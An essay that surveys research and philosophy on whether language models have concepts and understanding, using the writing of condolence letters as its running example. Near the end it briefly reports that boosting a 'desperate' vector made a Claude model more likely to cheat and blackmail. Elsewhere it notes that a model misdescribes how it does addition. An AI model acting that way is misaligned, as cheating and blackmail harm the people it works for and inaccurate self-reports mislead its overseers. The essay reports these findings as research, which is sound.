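Wang, Chen and colleagues also changed what three models knew and checked whether the change carried over between describing pictures and drawing them. They took about 100 items and, in some, replaced the name of one object with another, such as "banana" with "apple". They then trained each model either to describe or to draw pictures in the new way. Training on descriptions greatly changed the descriptions but hardly affected the drawings, and training on drawings hardly affected the descriptions. A little more carried over when they taught the models new facts instead of false ones.

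This is the most direct evidence against a single representation, because the researchers changed one ability and checked whether the other changed too. But such training may alter only the last step in producing an answer. A model could keep one representation of bananas and learn to output the word "apple" whenever that representation is active while it is describing a picture, which would leave its drawings the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to look inside the models, as the work with probes and interventions does.

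Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made a finer comparison by breaking 2,000 photographs down into more than 31,000 facts, such as the colour of a car or where a person stands in relation to a bench. A model answered a question about each fact and generated a picture from a description containing all of a photograph's facts. Each fact then had an understanding score, $u$, and a generation score, $g$, both between 0 and 1. The paper defines agreement as the average of $1-|g-u|$.

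The best agreement was 0.706, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored 0.795 overall for generation and 0.740 for understanding. With those scores, two unrelated abilities would still agree about 64 per cent of the time if every answer were simply right or wrong, and partial credit would raise that figure. Agreement can also come from shared difficulty, since a small object in the background is hard both to notice and to draw.

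The model MMaDA had the third-highest agreement, at 0.630, but scored only 0.265 for generation and 0.380 for understanding. Its agreement came largely from getting the same facts wrong in both tasks. When the researchers also took accuracy into account, its agreement fell to 0.144.

Nearly all the models in this study understood better than they generated. This is the opposite of the popular version of the paradox, which says that models can make what they can't understand. The result doesn't refute West and colleagues' hypothesis, because nobody compared the models with people who could draw equally well.

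### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Teachers trust a few exam questions to show whether a student understands what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, but models may misunderstand it in other ways.

To make this exact, they let $\mathcal X$ be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal X\to\{0,1\}$, which marks each piece of text as valid or invalid. There is one correct interpretation, $f^*$, and a set $\mathcal F_h$ of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of questions that is enough to test a person:

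$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\;\Rightarrow\; f=f^*$$

Suppose people either understand haiku correctly or think that the middle line has eight syllables. One question about the middle line is then enough to tell who understands, which makes it a keystone set. The question would work for models too if they could misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. But a model might answer "seven" and still accept poems that no person who gave that answer would accept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades.

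They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique (such as analogy), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and psychological bias (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

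The models classified about 28 per cent of the examples wrongly and failed at about 40 per cent of the generating and editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classifying is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing, and a guess is right half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generating, with 23 per cent of its examples wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62 per cent.

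In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem in this form, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out", according to PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks*. When the researchers asked whether these words rhymed, GPT-4o seemed to recognise that they didn't.

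GPT-4o got the definition and the judgment right here and failed only at the writing. The failure could be a slip, since GPT-4o writes each word once and can't go back to correct it. The example also raises a difficulty for the definition of potemkin understanding. GPT-4o treated "soft" as acceptable when it wrote the line and as unacceptable when it judged the line. No single function $f$ gives both answers, so GPT-4o may not have had any single interpretation of the rhyme scheme, even a strange one.

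A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people aren't as different from models as the framework assumes. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people can give examples of things they can't define. The study didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition, although the post's writer doubts that the figure would be as high as 20 or 30 per cent.

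Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about memorising. They tried a stricter exam that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and models that passed it did only a little better on further examples. They also give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Without a human comparison, though, we can't tell how much of the 28 or 40 per cent is specific to models. Some labels may also be disputable. The examples for psychological biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts may reasonably disagree about which bias a post shows.

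### Models that judge their own work

The same study tested more directly whether a model uses the same idea of a concept when it produces examples and when it judges them. A model first wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself in about a third of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.03.

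Many contradictions may therefore come from answering too quickly rather than from having two different ideas of a slant rhyme. The two DeepSeek models fit this explanation, as the one that reasons at length scored 0.04 and the other 0.13. But the extra reasoning seems to have made the model more consistent without making it more accurate, since it did no better at generating examples and did worse at editing them.

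Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the method to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to 491 concepts. In each of 12 tests, a model had to produce something with a given property and later judge whether it had that property. Because guessing succeeds more often in some tests than in others, they adjusted the rate of agreement $C$ using the rate $p$ expected by chance:

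$$C_{\text{adj}}=\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

For a yes-or-no question, agreement 90 per cent of the time gives an adjusted score of 0.8.

Scores varied greatly between tests. Models averaged 0.89 when they gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it, but 0.40 when they rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answered it. When they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then assess that explanation, their agreement was no better than chance. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and listed attributes such as being clearly marked, but later denied that the example had all those attributes.

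Repeating the same test usually gave the same result, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement. Badly formatted answers were also rare. But a model can score low without having two ideas of the concept. When asked to rewrite a question so that every original option is wrong, it may make a mistake and then answer the faulty question correctly. High scores can mislead as well, because a model that tends to say yes will approve much of its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

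They also compared consistency with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their medical exam scores. Within a single model, however, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes.

With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Much of the pattern also depends on the test with incomplete explanations, and models that approve their own incomplete explanations may also tend to leave out safety warnings when advising patients. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of a correct representation. If a model represented condolence letters as meant to settle the dead person's accounts, the letters it wrote and its judgments of them might agree perfectly.

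### What comes to mind for an abstract word

Explaining a concept can also mean saying what it brings to mind. People asked about art might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two psychological experiments of this kind with 21 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

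In the main experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. For each group, Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. Models gave more word associations than people and mentioned emotions less. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The second experiment, with different words and groups, gave almost the same result.

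The human figure is a demanding standard because it compares averages over many people. One person answering ten times might not match the average closely either, and ten runs of the same model are more like that person than like many people. But this can't easily explain why the models leaned towards word associations, or why models from different companies did so in the same way.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked about emotion and the senses directly. In a third experiment, the models rated how strongly 751 nouns related to each of 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with human ratings, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 per cent of the human figure when rating but only 32 per cent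 when listing.

So the models can tell that a word is connected with emotion but often don't mention it unless asked. Part of the reason may be the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because models without that training were somewhat closer to people. A model's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to what it relies on when it writes. A model asked what "condolence" brings to mind might list "sympathy" and "bereavement", where a person would remember standing at a graveside with nothing to say. The same model might still write to Margaret with a good sense of how she feels. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were active in replies to users, whether or not the model would have listed those emotions.

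### Skill without explanation

People can do many things they can't explain. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", but few could state a rule for the order of adjectives. If we required an explanation as evidence of representation, we would have to conclude that most fluent speakers don't represent the grammar of their own language. *The Future of Facts* similarly notes that people can recognise how good Shakespeare's prose is without being able to say why or write anything like it.

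Speakers who can't explain the order of adjectives still notice when someone gets it wrong. In grammar, the ability to produce correct sentences comes with the ability to recognise them, and explaining them is a separate skill. So a model's failure to explain condolence letters would be weak evidence that it had no representation of them. A failure to recognise them would be stronger evidence, as long as the test was fair.

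A fair test is hard to design because judging an example can be harder than producing one. A writer can choose an easy case, such as a letter about a conventional death, but a judge has to assess whatever arrives. Someone who writes perfectly good condolence letters might still hesitate over whether a card that only promises dinner on Thursday counts as one. Writing can also be the harder task when it is constrained, for example when a haiku has to include a particular word. A model's scores for producing and judging therefore can't show by themselves that it has separate representations for the two tasks. Researchers need to compare the model with people on the same cases, or check whether its mistakes in one task predict its mistakes in the other.

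For language models, explaining may be the easiest of the three skills, because their training data contain many definitions. A person who defines a sonnet correctly has usually read a few, but a model may have learned the definition separately from the poems. However, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models detected technical terms used in the wrong context but were unreliable at judging definitions. They overlooked missing parts and sometimes rejected correct definitions because of connections they had made up.

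This affects the test that Thomasson's view suggests, which is whether a model that writes condolence letters has a mostly correct idea of what they are for. If asked, a current model would very probably say that they comfort the bereaved. Thomasson could reasonably want more evidence than that answer, because the model might have learned it from an etiquette guide and not use it when writing the letters.

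Asking the model to judge unusual cases, such as the letter about the coffee machine and the card about dinner, would be more informative. The model could then revise a conventional letter for the widow who is relieved, and later judge several versions without knowing which was its own. If it made the same distinctions and the same mistakes in all these tasks, the best explanation would be that it used one representation of the letter's purpose throughout. That would leave open whether the model has the concept.

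## When a model has the concept, and when it understands

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is and who has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options: a representation in the mind, an ability, or what the logician Gottlob Frege called a sense, which is roughly a way of thinking about something that different people can share. None of these excludes machines by definition. A model has internal representations and abilities, so the question is which ones a concept requires.

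### Sorting and recombining

On the least demanding account, having a concept means being able to tell what falls under it from what doesn't. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists "discrimination abilities" among the things philosophers have taken concepts to be. On this account, a model would have the concept of a letter of condolence if it could tell such letters from other documents. Current models can surely tell them from invoices and recipes. Harder cases, such as a letter that offers sympathy but also asks for a loan, make the ability a matter of degree. Where the wording is enough to identify the category, this account doesn't require any grasp of purpose.

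A smoke alarm sorts smoky air from clean air, though, and few people think it has the concept of smoke. Even perfect sorting doesn't prove that a system can learn a new category, as Wu (2026) shows in *Map Users and Mapmakers* with two imaginary systems. Both classify devices by four features: a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. They apply the rule "trigger and charge" and get all sixteen combinations of features right. When they see labelled examples of a new category, one works out the new rule, while the other keeps applying the old one. No further test on the original category could have revealed this difference. Wu doesn't conclude that the second system lacks the concept it started with.

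Gareth Evans asked for more in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any other property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about. Someone who can think that Margaret is grieving and that David is tall must be able to think that Margaret is tall. The smoke alarm fails because it can't combine its one response with anything.

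A model that met Evans's constraint could use its idea of a condolence letter to think about letters that are late, forged or written to someone whose horse has died. Language models write sensibly about all of these. That isn't quite enough to meet the constraint, since a system could produce each combination by a separate narrow rule, and Evans required the same ability to be at work in all of them. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence, because a single vector applies to different characters in different situations. SDXL did worse with painters' styles. When given a prompt for a cow in Rembrandt's style, it put clothes on the cow.

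A strong version of the constraint may be too demanding for people as well. *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects it in favor of a weaker one, and describes the general claim as covering only some reasonable range of properties and things. Large language models plausibly pass such a test, but they could do so without understanding what the things in a category are for. Someone who thought condolence letters were a legal formality could still wonder whether Margaret's had arrived.

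### Drawing the right inferences

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke defined a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. His clearest example is the concept "and", which involves three inferences:

$$\frac{p\qquad q}{p\text{ and }q}\qquad\qquad\frac{p\text{ and }q}{p}\qquad\qquad\frac{p\text{ and }q}{q}$$

A thinker has the concept only if they find these inferences compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything else.

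A possession condition for "letter of condolence" would be much messier, but it would presumably include the step from "this is a letter of condolence to Margaret" to "this is meant to comfort Margaret or acknowledge her loss". If so, having the concept requires a grasp of purpose, and the person who thinks such letters are a legal formality lacks the concept, however well they sort the letters.

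Models would very probably take this step if someone asked them to. Peacocke's condition also concerns why a thinker takes it, and interpretability research can provide some evidence about that. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the symptoms in the prompt activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. This suggests that the model wasn't relying only on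 having learned that these words tend to occur together.

For a letter of condolence, the corresponding evidence would be a state representing this kind of letter that activated a state representing the reader's loss, which then influenced the choice of words. The "loving" vector shows at most one part of this causal chain. Even the whole chain might not satisfy Peacocke, since finding an inference compelling sounds like a conscious experience. If finding an inference compelling only means drawing it without further support, a model can do it.

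Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats inference as a social practice. Brandom considers a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot sorts well, but it doesn't treat "that's red" as a reason to say that something is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green. On this view, having a concept means mastering its inferential role, which is knowing what would justify applying it, what follows from applying it and what applying it rules out.

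This is the account that most clearly requires a grasp of purpose. Somebody who has mastered the role of "letter of condolence" knows that a death is a reason to send one and that a request for a loan doesn't belong in it. A language model does much better than the parrot here, because it can say what follows from calling something a condolence letter. But models also make mistakes after giving correct definitions, which suggests that their mastery is uneven.

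But Brandom also thinks that making a claim changes what the speaker is responsible for. Muhammad, in *Brandom on Reasons*, compares this to keeping score, where we work out what a claim amounts to by asking what it adds to the speaker's other commitments and what it excludes. A friend who writes "I'll bring dinner on Thursday" and doesn't turn up has let Margaret down, but if a model prints the same sentence and nobody signs it, Margaret has nobody to be disappointed in. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that current models, however sophisticated their behaviour, lack the standing that this kind of understanding depends on.

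One could reply that users hold models to what they have written, and that models often withdraw a statement when a user points out a contradiction. That may be a thin sort of commitment within one conversation. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, uses Brandom's ideas to shift the debate from whether a model's words refer to anything to who is accountable for them, since a model can refer successfully and still produce falsehoods. The person who signs a letter is usually accountable for it, so on Brandom's full account that person most clearly has the concept, and the model has at best the inferential half.

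### Causes and communities

Jerry Fodor rejected all these conditions. In *Concepts* (1998) he argued that having a concept depends on having a mental state with the right causal connection to the things the concept is about, not on any particular beliefs or inferences. But the wrong things can cause that state too. On a dark night, for example, a horse may make someone think "cow". Fodor's solution was that the thought is still about cows, since horses cause it only because cows do, whereas cows would still cause it even if horses didn't.

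A text model meets letters of condolence directly in training, because they are made of text, whereas it is easy to doubt that the model has any causal connection with cows. Suppose a state that normally activates for these letters also activates for the email to the football coach about "your loss on Saturday". If it does so only because real condolence letters activate it, on Fodor's account the state is about condolence letters and the email has activated it by mistake. Researchers could test this by training a similar model on data without condolence letters and checking whether the email still activated a state of the same kind.

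The account leaves out purpose, which causes a problem. If a company sent letters only to keep its customers but worded them like sincere ones, they would activate the state just as directly as sincere letters do, and neither effect would depend on the other. The state would then be about letters that read a certain way, which is not quite the category people have in mind. A model whose input also included who sent the letters, and why, might come closer to that category.

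Another possibility is that having a concept depends partly on other people. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who knows a good deal about arthritis, including that he has had it in his wrists for years. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh. Burge says that the man had a false belief about arthritis but had the concept all along, even though he misunderstood it.

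Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community that also uses the word "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. His belief would be true there, but it would not be about arthritis. Since nothing inside the man differs between the two stories, what he thinks must depend partly on how the people around him use the word.

If Burge's view applies to models, a model could have the concept of a condolence letter even if it thought such letters were for settling the dead person's accounts. It learned the word from people who use it correctly, so it would only need to accept correction. Burge therefore requires less grasp of purpose than Thomasson, who says makers need an idea of what they are making that largely matches everyone else's.

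Models accept correction, sometimes too easily. In Burge's example, the man with arthritis gave way to a doctor because he took the doctor to know what the word meant. Someone who gave way to every stranger would not be deferring to the community's usage. A better test would have one user insist that condolence letters are notices to creditors, and another point to a dictionary. A model that resisted the first user and yielded to the second, whatever its initial answer, would be behaving much like Burge's patient. It is harder to say whether the model would also have to be a member of the community, and not just a product of its writing.

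### Tiers of understanding

A person can have the concept of arthritis but understand very little about the disease. Understanding is usually thought to involve seeing how things are connected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide understanding into three tiers according to what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated for the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input named the bridge, described it in another language or showed a photograph of it. The feature activated most strongly only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

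The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts to form facts. Some facts are fixed, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, but a model may also have to track a changing situation. The transformer trained on Othello moves does this. Later researchers found that it records the disc on each square as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. After training on random games, its predictions depended only on the squares that made a move legal. After training on championship games, they also depended on distant squares, as a good player's choices do.

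Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it memorised the sums it was given. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers found that it had come to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles. It scores each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ roughly by

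$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes five different values. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer may do well for one value of $k$ but not for all five. The rule covers every sum, including those the network never saw.

Similar rules appear in large models. Queloz and Beckmann describe a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that does ordinary addition and also finds which month comes eight months after June. The model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

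For a letter of condolence, the lowest tier would be a state that responds to such letters in many wordings. The middle tier would connect them with deaths and mourners, and would represent who has died in this letter. The top tier would need something like a rule that leads from a reader's situation to what would comfort that reader. This tier involves the letter's purpose, and the evidence for it is the thinnest. The emotion vectors make the lower tiers plausible for the feelings involved, but they aren't evidence of such a rule.

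In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a single, thinner standard. A system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, stays stably connected to the thing and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many locally reliable pieces that no small set of principles unites. Freeborn also thinks people tend to confuse the question of whether language models understand language with the question of whether this gives them an understanding of the world. For example, a model could understand very well how to write a condolence letter but understand rather little about grief.

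### When the mechanisms are unlike ours

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raised an objection to the comparison with human understanding. Language models usually apply many mechanisms to a problem at once, some sound and some crude, and the crude ones can determine the output. In one case, researchers found a circuit that correctly assessed arguments by their logical form, but other mechanisms, which responded to whether the content was plausible, often had more influence on the answer. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument that began "All apples are vegetations" than one about apples and fruit. People take shortcuts too, but they can notice and override them, and they try to explain a lot with a few principles. Beckmann and Queloz concluded in 2025 that a model's understanding doesn't justify the same trust as the understanding of a mind that works this way.

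Their 2026 paper puts more of the blame on our idea of understanding. We expect a person who can explain addition to be able to add, and to add the way they explain, because we assume that both abilities come from the same understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimates that the answer is about 92, and the other works out from the last digits that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it used.

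This example counts against inferring that a model doesn't understand arithmetic because it uses rough guesses. A teacher has good reason to doubt the understanding of a pupil who relies on them, but the model's rough guess is part of a procedure that works. Queloz and Beckmann also warn against assuming that a model doesn't understand whenever a mechanism known to be sound is inactive, because another may be doing the same job. In one study of GPT-2, twenty searches for the circuit behind a single task found several sufficient circuits that had little in common.

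The taxi model that seemed to have learned an impossible map of Manhattan is their best case. In a later analysis, Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague recovered an accurate street map from the model's internal activity. When the destination was much further away than in training, or the researchers forced detours, the model represented the taxi's position too weakly and sometimes lost track of it. The invented streets in the earlier reconstruction were therefore a poor guide to the map the model had learned.

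Success can be just as misleading. Another version of GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews accurately as favourable or unfavourable, but it relied on actors' names, which happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in its training data. Swapping the name often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding by the source of an output. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if the output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that matches the parts of the subject relevant to the task and uses that match to get reliable results. The case must activate this circuitry in the right way, and the circuitry must control what the model produces. They separate the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry controls the output.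 A model might deeply understand what comforts people, but that understanding might have only a weak hold on its letters because the model falls back on stock phrases. Someone reading the letters couldn't distinguish this from shallow understanding.

The definition may be too broad. The adder in a pocket calculator has an internal structure that matches arithmetic and controls the output every time, yet hardly anyone says that the calculator understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that it does, within a very narrow scope, because their definition is meant for deciding when to trust an output, and a calculator's outputs can be trusted. But this suggests that the definition captures only part of what people want to know when they ask whether a model understands grief.

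The unusual mechanisms weaken the comparison less than they first seem to. They make it harder to infer one skill from another, such as inferring that a model can write a good condolence letter because it can explain them well. But they don't show that any particular skill is fake, since a model that adds correctly by combining two routes is still adding.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

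All of this assumes that a model's internal states are about something, which *Language Models and Meaning* gives a reason to doubt. Theories of meaning generally tie words to something outside language, such as the world, people's thoughts or social practices. A model that learns only from text seems to have none of these ties.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and, according to Bender and Koller, has no idea what the words are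 about, so it can't help.

Current models have been trained on a great deal of text about bears and would give plenty of advice, so the story is weaker as a prediction than as an argument about meaning. The story is also less clear-cut for condolences. If the islander wrote that her father had died, the octopus could send back just what her friend would have written, so anything missing from the reply would be something other than the right words. She would be comforted as long as she believed it came from him.

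One answer is that meaning lies largely in how words relate to one another. Linguists have long observed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how models use this by giving each word a position in a many-dimensional space. The position shifts with context, so "play" has a different position in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models derived concepts from descriptions, guided by a few examples. The paper concludes that language prediction alone can produce human-like representations.

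However, relations alone don't determine what a representation is about. The Othello model's record of the board would fit any other game with the same structure. If the record is about Othello, that must be partly because the training data followed the rules of Othello. What a representation is about therefore depends partly on its history. A model's use of "grief" descends from the writing of people who used the word because they or others were grieving. Most people who talk about Aristotle are in a similar position, since they know about him only through other people's words.

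Training might also give internal states meaning by giving them a function. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training selects states for their effects, much as evolution selects hearts for pumping blood. A state whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge can then misrepresent something, as it did when the model applied it to itself. Many models also no longer learn from text alone, and the bridge feature responded to photographs.

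Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, reject appeals to relations between concepts and to deference. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a letter that a model prints to Margaret means nothing until a person adopts it. The claim that meaning requires intentions is open to question, because a parking machine has no intentions and yet a ticket it prints saying "expires 14:30" is meaningful. Defenders of the argument can treat the two cases differently, since someone set up the machine to print expiry times, but nobody set up a language model to write that Margaret's husband was a kind man.

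Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that the dispute confuses questions about meaning with questions about agency. If we separate them, we can say that the sentence about Margaret's husband has its ordinary English meaning but that nobody has yet told her anything. This seems the most natural description of an unsent letter from a model. It also explains why she might feel deceived if she learned where the letter came from, even though she had understood every word.

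### Creativity without intentions

Some philosophers similarly hold that only an agent with intentions can be creative. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this the Intentional Agency Condition and argue for dropping it. The condition requires conscious intentions, so it is more demanding than the one Xhignesse places on makers of art.

Berys Gaut gives the main argument for the condition. Suppose someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a picture that is new and valuable. The person hasn't been creative, apparently because they didn't intend to make the picture. Defenders of the condition add that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and that it makes no sense to praise someone for what they aren't responsible for.

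Pearson and colleagues respond that many people now call AI creative, including philosophers who explicitly deny that it has intentions. They also found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and more common in news articles too. The phrase's spread isn't strong evidence because, as they point out, some writers may have been denying that AI is creative. Others may have meant AI for creative work, just as "creative software" usually means software for designers.

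Pearson and colleagues' positive proposal is more persuasive. It starts from Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison with a guitar tuned to an open chord, which sounds harmonious when someone strums it. The harmony isn't an accident, but the guitar didn't intend it either. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way. Pearson and colleagues object that a single success could still be a fluke, and that we wouldn't call a machine creative if it produced one good painting and broke down. They conclude that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and non-randomly. A person's intentions are good evidence of this ability, but repeated success, a design aimed at producing such things and a capacity to adapt to obstacles can show it too.

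This deals with the spilled paint, since the person in the studio couldn't do it again. But suppose the floor slopes so that whenever anyone trips, the paint forms a new and beautiful picture. The studio now produces good pictures reliably, but Gaut would presumably still say that nobody there is creative. Pearson and colleagues may call the studio creative, since they accept that people call evolution creative. They suggest that the word expresses approval of whatever produces the valuable things, and that it is praise only when the source is a person. The disagreement is then about whether calling something creative gives it credit, and examples of good pictures can't settle that.

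Giving up the condition would have limited consequences for making. A model could be creative in this sense and still have no concept of what it produced. It could also write a strikingly original page of sympathy that wasn't a letter of condolence, if such a letter requires an intention. A single moving letter would not show that the model was creative, because the ability can be seen only across many letters to different people.

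### Writing about pain

Crediting a model with creativity, as Pearson and colleagues emphasise, doesn't involve crediting it with consciousness. The same caution applies to what a model writes about. When a friend describes a throbbing tooth, we conclude that the friend is in pain. How far a description should change our minds depends on how much likelier it is if there is pain than if there isn't:

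$$\frac{P(\text{pain}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{no pain}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{pain})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{no pain})}\times\frac{P(\text{pain})}{P(\text{no pain})}$$

For the friend, the first fraction on the right is large, because people seldom complain of toothache without having it. A language model has learned from a huge number of descriptions by people in pain, and it would produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything. The fraction is therefore close to 1 for the model, and its description is almost no evidence either way.

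A concept of pain would be enough to explain why the description is so good. A model with this concept could connect injuries with complaints and a throbbing tooth with lost sleep, and select details that make a reader wince. Novelists do this for injuries they have never had. A surgeon born unable to feel pain could also have the concept on Burge's account, and probably on Brandom's.

Other philosophers think that a full concept of pain requires having felt it. They can appeal to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If pain is similar, a model that has never felt pain lacks part of the concept, even if it writes about pain convincingly.

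Evidence from inside a model needs the same care. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat and to blackmail, so the model uses its concept of desperation for more than writing about it. But strengthening the bridge feature made another model say that it was a bridge. If strengthening a feature for pain made a model write that it was in agony, that would show that the feature controls what the model writes about itself, but not that the model was in agony. Some philosophers hold that pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects, such as being caused by damage and making an animal avoid it. They could look for a state with that role in a model, but they would have to examine how the model works, not how well it describes pain.

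"I know how much this hurts" is a common line in letters of condolence. When a model writes it for someone else to send, its truth depends on the person who signs the letter.
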